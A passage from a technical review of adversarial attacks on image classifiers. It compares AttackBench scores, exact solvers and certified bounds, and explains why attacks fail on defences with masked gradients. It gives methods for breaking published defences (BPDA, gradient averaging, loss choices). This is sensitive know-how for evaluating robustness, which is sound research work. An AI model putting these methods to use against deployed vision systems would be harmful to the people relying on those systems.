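where ρ is the network's ordinary accuracy, A is the area under the attack's own curve from 0 to ε₀, and A* is the area under the best curve. The product ρε₀ is the area that an attack would leave if it broke nothing. An attack that matches the best distance on every image scores 1, and one that breaks nothing within ε₀ scores 0. The final score is the average over all the networks for a dataset, which Cinà and colleagues give as a percentage.

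Take the five images with minimal distances of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and suppose the pool finds all of these. Then ρ = 0.8, ε₀ = 0.9 and ρε₀ = 0.72. The area under the best curve is the mean of the five distances, 0.42. Now suppose that one attack returns 0.55 instead of 0.4 for the third image and fails on the last. The failure counts as 0.9 because the curve stops there, so the attack's area is (0 + 0.2 + 0.55 + 0.6 + 0.9)/5 = 0.45. Its optimality is

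> (0.72 − 0.45) / (0.72 − 0.42) = 0.27/0.30 = 0.9.

Failing to break the last image does not affect the score, because even the best attack breaks that image only at the very end of the curve, where there is no area left to gain. The score is therefore a poor measure of how well an attack does on the hardest images.

One very robust image can also inflate all the scores. If the last minimal distance were 3 instead of 0.9, ε₀ would rise to 3 and the same attack would score 0.98. Small differences between high scores may therefore reflect noticeable differences in distance.

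### Results by norm

The table gives the scores of leading attacks. A dash means the attack was not among the five best for that dataset and norm. VFGA is a sparse attack that stops as soon as it succeeds.

| Norm | Attack | CIFAR-10 score | CIFAR-10 seconds | ImageNet score | ImageNet seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 98.4 | 292 | 99.8 | 345 |
| ℓ0 | FMN | 85.3 | 279 | 87.5 | 359 |
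| ℓ0 | VFGA | 80.2 | 106 | 71.2 | 76 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 93.2 | 280 | 97.3 | 339 |
| ℓ1 | Auto-PGD | 90.9 | 892 | 98.0 | 1,086 |
| ℓ1 | FMN | 90.4 | 276 | – | – |
| ℓ2 | DDN | 92.9 | 278 | 98.6 | 336 |
| ℓ2 | Auto-PGD | 92.9 | 709 | 95.9 | 334 |
| ℓ2 | Targeted Auto-PGD | 92.2 | 642 | 98.1 | 325 |
| ℓ2 | FMN | 90.8 | 275 | 97.1 | 363 |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD | 97.6 | 626 | 99.2 | 359 |
| ℓ∞ | Auto-PGD | 97.5 | 712 | 97.0 | 334 |
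| ℓ∞ | BIM | 94.6 | 692 | 98.0 | 1,294 |
| ℓ∞ | PDPGD | 90.8 | 285 | 98.2 | 409 |

Neither family is stronger in general. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, DDN ties with Auto-PGD, and the five best attacks are within about two points of each other. In ℓ2 on ImageNet, even BIM, a simple attack from 2016, scored 97.3 when combined with the search over budgets.

Fixed-budget attacks ranked first to fourth in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, but much of their lead came from two networks. With the original code, targeted Auto-PGD scored 97.6 on the certified network and 94.7 on the one with masked gradients, while FMN scored 80.0 and 81.1. On the network by Wang and colleagues, targeted Auto-PGD scored 99.8 and FMN scored 98.7. On ImageNet, FMN and PDPGD were within a point of the leader.

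Minimum-norm attacks have a clearer advantage in ℓ0, where σ-zero was at least 12 points ahead of every other attack. VFGA was much faster than σ-zero, but it succeeded on only 63.6% of the ImageNet images. In ℓ1, PDPGD led on CIFAR-10, and Auto-PGD led narrowly on ImageNet but took three times as long. EAD had an ℓ1 score of 90.7 on ImageNet and took only 78 seconds, because it made about 600 passes instead of 2,000.

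### Is DDN really faster than Auto-PGD?

In the CIFAR-10 timings, DDN is two and a half times as fast as Auto-PGD for the same ℓ2 score, mostly because of differences in software. In a search over budgets, each image soon needs its own ε, and only AdvLib lets a fixed-budget attack use a different ε for each image in a batch. The other implementations take longer to make the same number of passes.

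The times in the main results are also those of each attack's slowest network, while the pass counts are averages. A comparison on a single network is easier to interpret. These are the ℓ2 results for the network by Wang and colleagues:

| Attack | Source of the code | Score | Passes | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALMA | AdvLib | 98.4 | 1,998 | 281 |
| Targeted Auto-PGD | original | 97.5 | 1,338 | 642 |
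| Targeted Auto-PGD | AdvLib | 96.8 | 1,262 | 184 |
| DDN | Foolbox | 96.6 | 1,998 | 278 |
| Auto-PGD | original | 96.0 | 1,850 | 709 |
| Auto-PGD | AdvLib | 95.7 | 1,990 | 277 |
| Carlini-Wagner | Foolbox | 94.4 | 1,542 | 215 |
| FAB | original | 93.6 | 1,810 | 272 |
| DeepFool | Foolbox | 50.0 | 113 | 16 |

With the AdvLib code, Auto-PGD was as fast as DDN and nearly as strong. Targeted Auto-PGD took a third less time than DDN and scored slightly higher. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, it took 137 seconds and scored 98.7, compared with 262 seconds and 98.0 for DDN. But averaged over all five CIFAR-10 networks, the AdvLib version of targeted Auto-PGD scored 90.9, two points below DDN.

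DeepFool was by far the fastest of these attacks, but it used only 113 passes because it stops at the first adversarial example.

### Carlini-Wagner, FAB and DeepFool

None of these three attacks reached the top five in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, for reasons visible in their scores on the individual networks. The Carlini-Wagner scores are for its best version, from AdvLib.

| Attack | Undefended | Wang | Stutz | Certified | Masked gradients | Average |
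| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDN | 98.0 | 96.6 | 97.9 | 88.7 | 83.2 | 92.9 |
| Auto-PGD | 97.9 | 96.0 | 96.6 | 81.1 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.0 | 94.4 | 81.3 | 58.2 | 79.0 | 81.8 |
| ALMA | 98.9 | 98.4 | 62.5 | 82.8 | 37.6 | 76.0 |
| FAB | 96.8 | 93.6 | 96.8 | 84.1 | 1.4 | 74.5 |
| DeepFool | 67.2 | 50.0 | 27.1 | 57.6 | 0.9 | 40.6 |

Despite its shortened search, Carlini-Wagner was only two points behind DDN on the undefended network and on Wang's. Most of the gap between them came from the other three networks. AttackBench limited Carlini-Wagner to 2,000 passes, about an eighth of the number it made in the ALMA experiments. This is a fair test for someone with little computing time, but it does not show how much of the gap comes from the limit or whether the attack would remain behind in a longer run.

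FAB's average is much lower because of one network, which masks its gradients. Without that network, FAB would average 92.8, close to Auto-PGD's 92.9 on the same four networks. FAB and DeepFool both step towards a linear estimate of the boundary, and a useless gradient makes that estimate useless. They eventually found adversarial examples for more than 90% of the images on the network with masked gradients, but at distances so large that their scores were close to zero.

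ALMA had the highest score on Wang's network and tied for the highest on the undefended one, but it missed the top five because of its results on two of the other networks. A tester with an ordinary adversarially trained network might do better with ALMA than with the overall winner.

### The same attack in different libraries

The library often affected the score more than the attack did. In ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD scored 90.9, while ART's version scored about 26. Cinà and colleagues found that ART restarts the attack five times by default, while the original runs it once. The restarts use up the passes at the first few budgets, so the search ends before it reaches smaller budgets. Restarts may not be the only cause, because ART's version scored about 96 in ℓ2 on two of the five networks.

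On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD scored 36.2 in ℓ2 and 39.1 in ℓ∞, while the AdvLib version scored 95.9 and 97.0. The original used cross-entropy and AdvLib used the DLR loss. This agrees with the earlier evidence for DLR, but a gain of nearly 60 points is much larger than the usual difference between the two losses. The rest of the code also differs between the versions, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain is due to DLR. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, the original scored two points more than AdvLib on average. The paper is also inconsistent about the ImageNet results in ℓ2, since its list of the best attacks groups the two versions together as giving similar results.

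Other attacks varied almost as much between implementations. On Wang's network, FMN in ℓ2 scored 96.4 with the original code and 48.0 with Foolbox's. On the network by Stutz and colleagues, BIM in ℓ2 scored 95.0 with Foolbox and 0.7 with ART. Both versions of BIM succeeded on more than 90% of the images, so a success rate without a limit on perturbation size would have shown almost nothing wrong.

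AdvLib has two versions of DDN, one of which apparently doesn't round images to storable pixel values. On the network by Stutz and colleagues, that version scored 98.0 and the other 82.4. The winning score of 92.9 therefore belongs to the version without rounding, whose images might change slightly when saved to a file.

Some implementations did not run properly. The original Brendel-Bethge code crashes if any of its starting images is classified correctly. Foolbox's version made 646 forward passes but only two backward passes per image on Wang's network, so it hardly used gradients and fooled the network on almost no images. Its place among the worst attacks in AttackBench is therefore weak evidence about the algorithm, which did well in tests by Brendel and colleagues and by Pintor and colleagues. Cinà and colleagues also found that TorchAttacks' DeepFool can fail on a batch because of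 an indexing error, and that Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN can crash during its projection step.

### What the best attacks have in common

Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient or take only its sign, so its size does not affect the length of a step.

The attacks that ranked first also shorten their steps as they run. Cinà and colleagues conclude that this helps an attack converge on a smaller perturbation. The benefit looks modest in ℓ∞, where BIM came within three points of the leader on CIFAR-10 with steps of constant length. Most of the best attacks use plain gradient descent, and a few use Adam or momentum.

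Successful attacks share these features, but AttackBench did not test the effect of each one separately. DeepFool also rescales the gradient, yet it was among the worst attacks in ℓ2, so rescaling is not enough if the attack stops at the first boundary point it reaches.

### How far to trust the ranking

Scionis and colleagues, whose 2026 framework extends the optimality score to combinations of attacks, point out that the score compares an attack with the rest of the pool. If every attack misses the nearest adversarial example, the best one can still score close to 100. This matters most in ℓ0, where the CIFAR-10 pool had six implementations, compared with 42 in ℓ2. σ-zero probably supplied most of the best distances there, so its score of 98.4 shows that it beat the other five implementations but is much weaker evidence of how close it came to the true minimum.

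Some low scores are inconsistent with the formula. In ℓ2, TorchAttacks' version of Auto-PGD made one forward pass per image and no backward pass, so it can have broken only images the network already misclassified. It should score 0, but the appendix by Cinà and colleagues lists its score as between 56 and 71, depending on the network. On the network with masked gradients, TorchAttacks' FAB broke almost nothing and scored 50, while the original FAB broke most images and scored 1.4. This fault should hardly affect the leading attacks, which break nearly every image, but it makes the order of the weakest implementations less reliable.

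Default settings are a reasonable choice for a benchmark, because many people use attacks without tuning them. They also favour attacks whose defaults suit these networks. Pintor and colleagues had found that some attacks depend strongly on their settings, so a tester who tuned the attacks might rank them differently.

Four of the tested attacks come from people who also built AttackBench. Rony worked on DDN and ALMA, Pintor and Biggio on FMN, and Cinà, Pintor and Biggio on σ-zero. Rony also wrote AdvLib with Ben Ayed, another AttackBench author. DDN leads in ℓ2 and σ-zero in ℓ0, but attacks by other groups lead in ℓ1 and ℓ∞, and ALMA did poorly on average. The code is public, so others can check the results. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge the risk that someone could use this openness to tune a new attack to the known networks and images.

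Cinà and colleagues report 815 experiments, but the tests they list add up to 650, with 510 from running 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 networks and 140 from running 35 implementations on four ImageNet networks. The version published at the AAAI conference in 2025 has the same total and list. The discrepancy does not affect any individual score.

Cinà and colleagues promised to update the ranking continuously, but it seems to have changed little in its first year. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarised the same 102 implementations and nine networks without adding scores. In September 2025 the project page by Cinà, Rony and Pintor still listed the same totals. The benchmark does not include LogBarrier, boundary projection, SuperDeepFool, MALT or PMA, so it does not measure how well they perform with 2,000 passes.

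## How close do attacks come to the true nearest boundary?

AttackBench compares attacks only with one another, so its scores don't measure how close any attack comes to the true minimal distance. An exact solver can compute that distance for small networks, and several groups have used one to measure how far attacks overshoot it.

### Solving a small network exactly

Exact methods depend on simple hidden units. Many image networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(z, 0), where z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant. A ReLU is either active, with output z, or inactive, with output 0. Once a solver fixes the state of every unit, the network is linear, and finding the nearest adversarial example in ℓ∞ or ℓ1 becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The full problem is difficult because n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states.

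Take an image with a single pixel of value 0.5, let t be the change to that pixel, and suppose that

> margin = 1 − 2.5t − 15 · max(−t − 0.1, 0).

The network has one ReLU, so there are two cases. If the ReLU is inactive (t ≥ −0.1), the margin is 1 − 2.5t, which reaches zero at t = 0.4. If it is active, the margin is 2.5 + 12.5t, which reaches zero at t = −0.2. The minimal distance is therefore 0.2. An attack that follows the gradient from the original image would brighten the pixel and return a distance of 0.4.

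*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a satisfiability solver, a program that determines whether any input meets a set of constraints. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, by letting a unit's output temporarily disagree with its input. The solver corrects these violations as it goes and splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only when necessary, so it doesn't have to try every combination of cases. Each run shows whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance, and a binary search over the distance narrows down the minimum.

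Katz and colleagues tested networks with 300 ReLUs from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. For one input, the solver took 6 seconds to prove that no adversarial example existed within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.01, but about four hours to prove it for 0.1.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. If a unit's input z lies between a negative bound l and a positive bound u, its output y satisfies

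> y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), y ≤ u·a, where a is 0 or 1.

The second and fourth constraints force y to be 0 when a = 0, and the first and third force y to equal z when a = 1. In the one-pixel example, t lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so z = −t − 0.1 lies between −0.6 and 0.4, and the last two constraints become y ≤ z + 0.6(1 − a) and y ≤ 0.4a. The solver finds the minimal ℓ∞ distance by requiring the label to be wrong and minimising a variable that must be at least as large as every pixel's change.

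A unit needs no variable a if its bounds show that it is always active or always inactive. In the example, the unit is always inactive for budgets up to 0.1. On an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, only 121 units on average remained undecided at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, and the solver settled over 95% of the images without splitting any units. Tjeng and colleagues report that their solver found minimal distances 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex.

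### Why the general problem is hard

No shortcut of this kind is likely to work for every network. Katz and colleagues proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, by showing that such a network can encode a logic problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can evaluate a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

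> 1 − max(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃), 0).

A negated variable enters the sum as 1 minus its value. The result for each clause is 1 if at least one of its three terms is true and 0 if all three are false. The network adds up these results, so its output equals the number of clauses only when every clause holds. (Extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A fast way to decide whether the output can reach that number would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

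*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proved the corresponding result for attacks, that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a budget is NP-complete. Both results concern the worst case and rely on networks built for the proof. The problem may be much easier for a trained network, as the 121 undecided units suggest.

### How far Carlini-Wagner overshoots

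In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) compared the distances found by the Carlini-Wagner attack with the exact minimum distances on an MNIST network with about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden units. They attacked ten images towards each of the nine wrong classes, giving 90 cases. For each case, they used Reluplex to search for a closer adversarial example, starting from the attack's result. They repeated the experiment on an adversarially trained version of the network.

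The table covers only the cases that Reluplex finished. The last column averages the percentage gaps of individual cases, so it differs from the gap between the two means.

| Network and norm | Cases finished | Carlini-Wagner mean | Exact mean | Average gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
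| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues disregard the third row because so few cases finished. The first row also leaves out more than half of its cases, and the attack may have done better or worse on those. Reluplex stopped each search once it had determined the distance to within 0.001, which is about 3% of the mean in the first row.

Some errors were much larger than the averages. In many cases the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found. Carlini and colleagues traced these errors to local minima. The gradient initially led away from the nearest example, as it does in the one-pixel network. When they first moved the image slightly towards the nearest example, gradient descent found it. Random starting moves did not help much. Running the attack against every target class would not reliably correct the error,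 because when it did badly for one class, it often did badly for the same image's other classes.

The overshoot hardly affected the comparison between the two networks. In the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both, adversarial training raised the mean exact distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack's figures, 0.042 and 0.18, give a factor of 4.3. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the nearest adversarial example was closer after training.

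### Does a pool of attacks do better?

Marro and Lombardi ran a much larger comparison in ℓ∞ on more than 2,200 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained nine networks per dataset, each with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and computed the exact distances to the nearest boundary with the solver from Tjeng and colleagues. For each image, they kept the closest result from BIM, PGD, FGSM, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, the Brendel-Bethge attack and random noise.

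The pool's mean distance was 4.1% above the exact mean on MNIST and 2.2% above it on CIFAR-10. Faster attack settings gave almost the same results, 4.7% and 2.0%, and took about eight hours on one desktop computer. The main experiment, including the exact solutions, took about 45,000 hours of processor time.

The overshoot was also predictable. Marro and Lombardi fitted a straight line relating the pool's distances to the exact ones, and it explained over 99% of the variation on average (an R² of 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10). A tester could therefore correct much of the error for a network of this kind. BIM, Brendel-Bethge and Carlini-Wagner provided most of the pool's accuracy on MNIST, with an R² of 0.988 on their own. Removing FGSM and random noise from the full pool made almost no difference.

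These results support using a pool as a reference, as AttackBench does, but the networks were far from typical. The CIFAR-10 networks classified only 32 to 56% of clean images correctly. Marro and Lombardi also had to exclude the cases where the solver did not reach the exact minimum, about 12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10. If those cases were also harder for the attacks, the true average overshoot is larger. The researchers published the exact and attacked images as a dataset, UG100, so others can test new attacks against the same minima.

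### Certified lower bounds

When an exact solution would take too long, a solver can often still prove a lower bound on the minimal distance. One way is to let the variable a in the ReLU encoding take any value between 0 and 1. The output y can then lie anywhere in the triangle

> y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the one-pixel example, this allows an output of up to 0.24 when z = 0, although the real unit outputs 0. The relaxed network can produce every output that the real one can, and others. If the correct class has the highest logit for every output in this larger set, no perturbation within the budget can change the label. Otherwise, the image may or may not be vulnerable.

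Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, made this check fast enough to use during training. Solving the relaxed linear program for every image and rival class would take too long, so they used its dual, in which every valid solution gives a lower bound on the margin. Once the bounds l and u are known, one backward pass through a modified copy of the network produces such a solution. They then trained networks to give the correct class the highest score over the whole relaxed set.

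For a single image, the minimal distance must lie between the largest distance within which a proof rules out adversarial examples and the smallest distance at which an attack succeeds. This interval can be wide. On small MNIST networks without robust training, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified ℓ∞ distance was less than half the exact minimum on average. Most of the interval then lies below the minimum, since the attacks above typically came within about 12% of it.

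### An attack, a proof and the exact answer at one budget

Likewise, at a fixed budget, an attack gives a lower limit on the share of test images that are vulnerable, and certificates give an upper limit. Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact share for five MNIST networks. All the percentages in the table include images that the network mislabels without any attack. The last column gives the best upper limit from earlier certificates.

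| Training | ℓ∞ budget | Clean error | Error under PGD | Exact error | Certified limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wong and Kolter | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 15.41% |
| Wong and Kolter | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| Wong and Kolter | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| Wong and Kolter | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

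PGD was closer to the exact answer than the certificates were on every network, but it became less reliable as the budget grew. Among the vulnerable images that the network classified correctly before the attack, PGD missed about 11% in the first row and 43% in the last.

The misses were concentrated among images whose minimal distance was just below the budget. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that such images have only a small region of adversarial examples within the budget, so fewer starting points lead PGD to it. They warn that a network could look robust to PGD if training moved many minimal distances to just under the tested budget. A minimum-norm attack also misjudges such images when it overestimates their minimal distance. If the minimal distance is 0.098 and the attack overshoots by 5%, it returns 0.103, and the image counts as robust at 0.1.

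Finlay and colleagues attacked the network in the first row with LogBarrier and BIM. The certificate limits the network's error to 5.82% at a distance of 0.1, and neither attack broke more than 3% of the images. The researchers present this result as validation of the guarantee, and it is a useful check for mistakes in the proof or the code. But it is little evidence of the attacks' strength, because a very weak attack would also have stayed below 5.82%.

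Comparing the 3% with the exact error of 4.38% is a better test. If the 3% includes images that the network already mislabelled, the attacks found at most about two thirds of the errors. Some of that shortfall could be due to chance. Finlay and colleagues used 1,000 images for their other MNIST networks, and in a random sample of that size, a true share of 4.38% has a standard error of about 0.65 percentage points. If the 3% excludes images that were already mislabelled, the comparable exact figure is 2.49%, and the attacks may have missed very little.

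### Why exact checks stop at small networks

The difficulty of finding an exact answer depends on more than a network's size. Tjeng and colleagues almost completely solved a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, trained by Wong and Kolter's method, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They narrowed its exact error under attack to between 77.29% and 77.60%, but the network is of little practical use because it mislabels 72.93% of the test images even without an attack. For an MNIST network with only 500 ReLUs and a different kind of provable training, the solver could narrow the error only to between 14.36% and 30.81%, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. The MNIST network was harder to solve even though it had fewer undecided ReLUs, about 298 on average compared with 1,906 for the CIFAR-10 network. However, the solver could rule out about seven of the nine wrong classes in advance on the CIFAR-10 network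 and none on the MNIST network, and Tjeng and colleagues found that solving tends to take longer when fewer classes can be ruled out.

An exact answer also describes the network as a mathematical function, but a computer rounds the result of each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows how much this can matter by modifying the MNIST network from Wong and Kolter. One modified version, which has extra units that detect the precision of the arithmetic, classifies 98.11% of images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. The modifications are deliberate sabotage, and rounding would normally have a much smaller effect, but they show that a proof about the mathematical function may not hold for the program that runs.

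Researchers must still choose between slow exact solutions and looser bounds, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) lists several certificates that need less computation, including interval bound propagation, which tracks only the lowest and highest values each unit can take, and randomised smoothing, whose guarantee holds only with high probability.

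For a large ImageNet network, the best available reference is therefore usually the smallest distance found by many attacks, and nobody knows how far that distance is from the true minimum. The overshoot of 2 to 5% that Marro and Lombardi measured may not carry over, because an ImageNet network can have hundreds of times as many parameters as their largest one. Their figures also apply only to ℓ∞, and their pool of attacks did not include newer ones such as Auto-PGD, DDN and FMN, which might come closer to the minimum.

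## When does each kind of attack fail?

In the comparisons with exact solutions, attacks overestimated the minimal distance by a few per cent on average. Their errors have been much larger on some published defences, often because the defence made the gradients useless but left adversarial examples close to the original images. Attacks can also fail because of how they search, and the two families differ in how this happens.

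### Gradient masking

When gradient masking follows directly from the design of a defence, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call the gradients obfuscated. They describe three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. The defence contains a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or a numerically unstable calculation.
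- Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the defence alters the image or the network at random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence passes the image through a network many times in a row. The backward pass multiplies the derivatives of all the stages. If each of 100 stages halves the gradient, it shrinks by a factor of about 10³⁰.

Athalye and his co-authors examined nine defences that had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a proof, at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a closely related method, and the attacks did not overturn the claims made for either.

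Each form has a remedy. Suppose a defence rounds both pixels of the two-pixel image to the nearest 0.1 before classifying it. The margin then changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker can include the rounding when computing the margin but ignore it when computing the gradient, which is then (3, 4) again. One ℓ∞ step of 0.3 leads to (0.2, 0.2), where the margin is −0.1 and the attack succeeds. Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Against randomness, they use expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many random draws. For very deep computations, they either use BPDA or rewrite the problem in variables whose gradients neither vanish nor explode.

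The table gives one example of each form, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

| Defence | Masking | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros, and PixelDefend replaces the image with a similar one that a generative model considers more probable. The 30% in the first row is well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The defenders had trained their network against a weak attack, so it did not learn to resist a stronger one.

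### Which attacks does masking affect?

Shattered and stochastic gradients harm both kinds of attack, because each kind uses gradients to choose a direction. Athalye and colleagues used PGD in ℓ∞ and a Carlini-Wagner attack in ℓ2, and repaired the gradients in both cases.

When the softmax saturates so much that the gradient rounds to zero, the choice of loss matters more than whether the attack seeks the nearest boundary or uses a fixed budget. PGD and DDN both fail with cross-entropy, while attacks of either kind that use the logits directly can still work.

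A tiny but nonzero gradient does not slow PGD down, but it can make minimum-norm attacks overestimate the distance to the boundary if they use the gradient's length to estimate it. These attacks include DeepFool, FAB and, in its first steps, FMN. In the linear example, the estimate was 2/5 = 0.4. If a defence made the margin almost flat near the image, with a slope of 0.05, the estimate would be 2/0.05 = 40, even if the margin fell steeply a little further out.

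Attacks that use only scores or labels do not need gradients, but randomness can still defeat them. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) name randomised models as the most common kind on which such attacks failed at the time.

The network by Xiao and colleagues that lowered FAB's score so much in AttackBench has shattered gradients by design. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive and make the logits jump. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that even 400 steps of PGD seemed to succeed on this defence only by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at every step. After 100 steps, the accuracy of an adversarially trained version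 was 0.16%, compared with the 50.0% its designers had claimed. AutoAttack had left a similar network at 18.50%. The averaging took two million gradients per image, about 2,000 times the number of passes AttackBench allows, so neither family could have used this method within the benchmark's limit.

### Failures of the search

A fixed-budget attack can stall where the loss is almost flat. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) reproduced the published test of a detector for adversarial images. The test used PGD without rescaling the gradient, so a small gradient produced a small step, and the attack left accuracy at 77%. Rescaling the gradient and doubling the number of steps to 100 reduced accuracy to 1%.

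Auto-PGD rescales its gradients automatically, but its results on such defences still depended on the loss function. The table gives robust accuracy on 100 images per defence. The repaired attacks include the changes each defence required.

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
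| Detector for adversarial images | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |
| Network by Xiao and colleagues | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |

Cross-entropy failed on the distilled network, and DLR failed on the detector. Deep neural rejection adds a class for suspicious inputs, and its scores are often nearly equal. The denominator of the DLR loss is then close to zero, which makes the loss unreliable for guiding the attack. Running Auto-PGD with both losses would have exposed the first three defences, but breaking the last two required averaging over many gradients, which neither version did.

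PGD can also get stuck at a local maximum of the loss where the model still classifies the input correctly. Restarting from other random points sometimes helps, and Carlini and colleagues recommend at least ten starting points.

The equivalent error in a minimum-norm attack is harder to notice, because the attack still returns a valid adversarial example. That example may lie on a distant part of the boundary, as happened with the Carlini-Wagner attack in some of the exact comparisons. Carlini and Wagner choose random restarts within a ball around the original image, using the smallest successful distance so far as the radius. This concentrates the restarts where a closer example could lie, but gradient descent may still lead them all to the same distant one.

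Attacks that begin on the mislabelled side of the boundary can also fail to find a starting point. If a network labelled all heavily noisy images "frog", LogBarrier might never find a starting point for a picture of a frog by adding noise alone. The Brendel-Bethge attack can start from a photograph of something else, or from an adversarial example that PGD found with a large budget.

### Attacks that fail together

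Testing a defence with several attacks adds little if the attacks share a weakness. Pang and colleagues proposed an ensemble defence that averages the probabilities of several networks trained to disagree about the wrong classes. They tested it with BIM, PGD and MIM (BIM with momentum), which are almost the same attack, and ran each for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 and improved the attack in stages.

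| Attack | Remaining accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| PGD with the original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, repeated three times | 7% |
| Brendel-Bethge on the remaining images, 20 steps | 5% |
| Brendel-Bethge, repeated | 0% |

Better settings for PGD accounted for 41 of the 48 points. The Brendel-Bethge attack, which approaches the boundary from the other side, broke the images on which PGD had stopped making progress. This shows that combining the two families helps, but not that Brendel-Bethge would have done better than PGD alone on the whole test set. In later tests by Pintor and colleagues, Auto-PGD by itself reduced the same kind of ensemble to 0%, but they give their CIFAR-10 budget as 8/255, about three times as large as the earlier one.

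The original evaluation also included two minimum-norm attacks, Carlini-Wagner and EAD, with 1,000 iterations each. Tramèr and colleagues consider that rather few, since both attacks also have to search for a penalty constant. Adding a second family of attacks therefore doesn't help much if a tester runs both families for too few iterations.

Different attacks can also be sensitive to a network's confidence. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) analysed 19 networks trained for robustness. They found that both overconfidence and underconfidence distorted estimates of robustness, and that untargeted attacks led to only a few of the possible wrong classes. Attacks using a new loss function based on these findings succeeded more often on all 19 networks than attacks using earlier losses.

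The cross-entropy gradient may explain why underconfidence matters. If ten classes have nearly equal probabilities, the gradient gives all nine rivals about the same weight, so the attack pushes all their logits up at once instead of concentrating on the easiest one. Overconfidence makes the gradient vanish, and correcting the scale of the logits is not always enough for the attack to succeed. Another defence by Pang and colleagues had a largest logit near 0 and others near −200, and dividing the logits by a large constant reduced its accuracy only from 24% to 18%. That network assigns an image to the class whose reference point is nearest to the image's internal features. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked those distances directly, one target class at a time, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

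### Checks that reveal a failed attack

Some results are impossible for a correctly working attack, so a tester can detect a failure without knowing the true minimal distances. Carlini and colleagues recommend two checks on the robustness curve.

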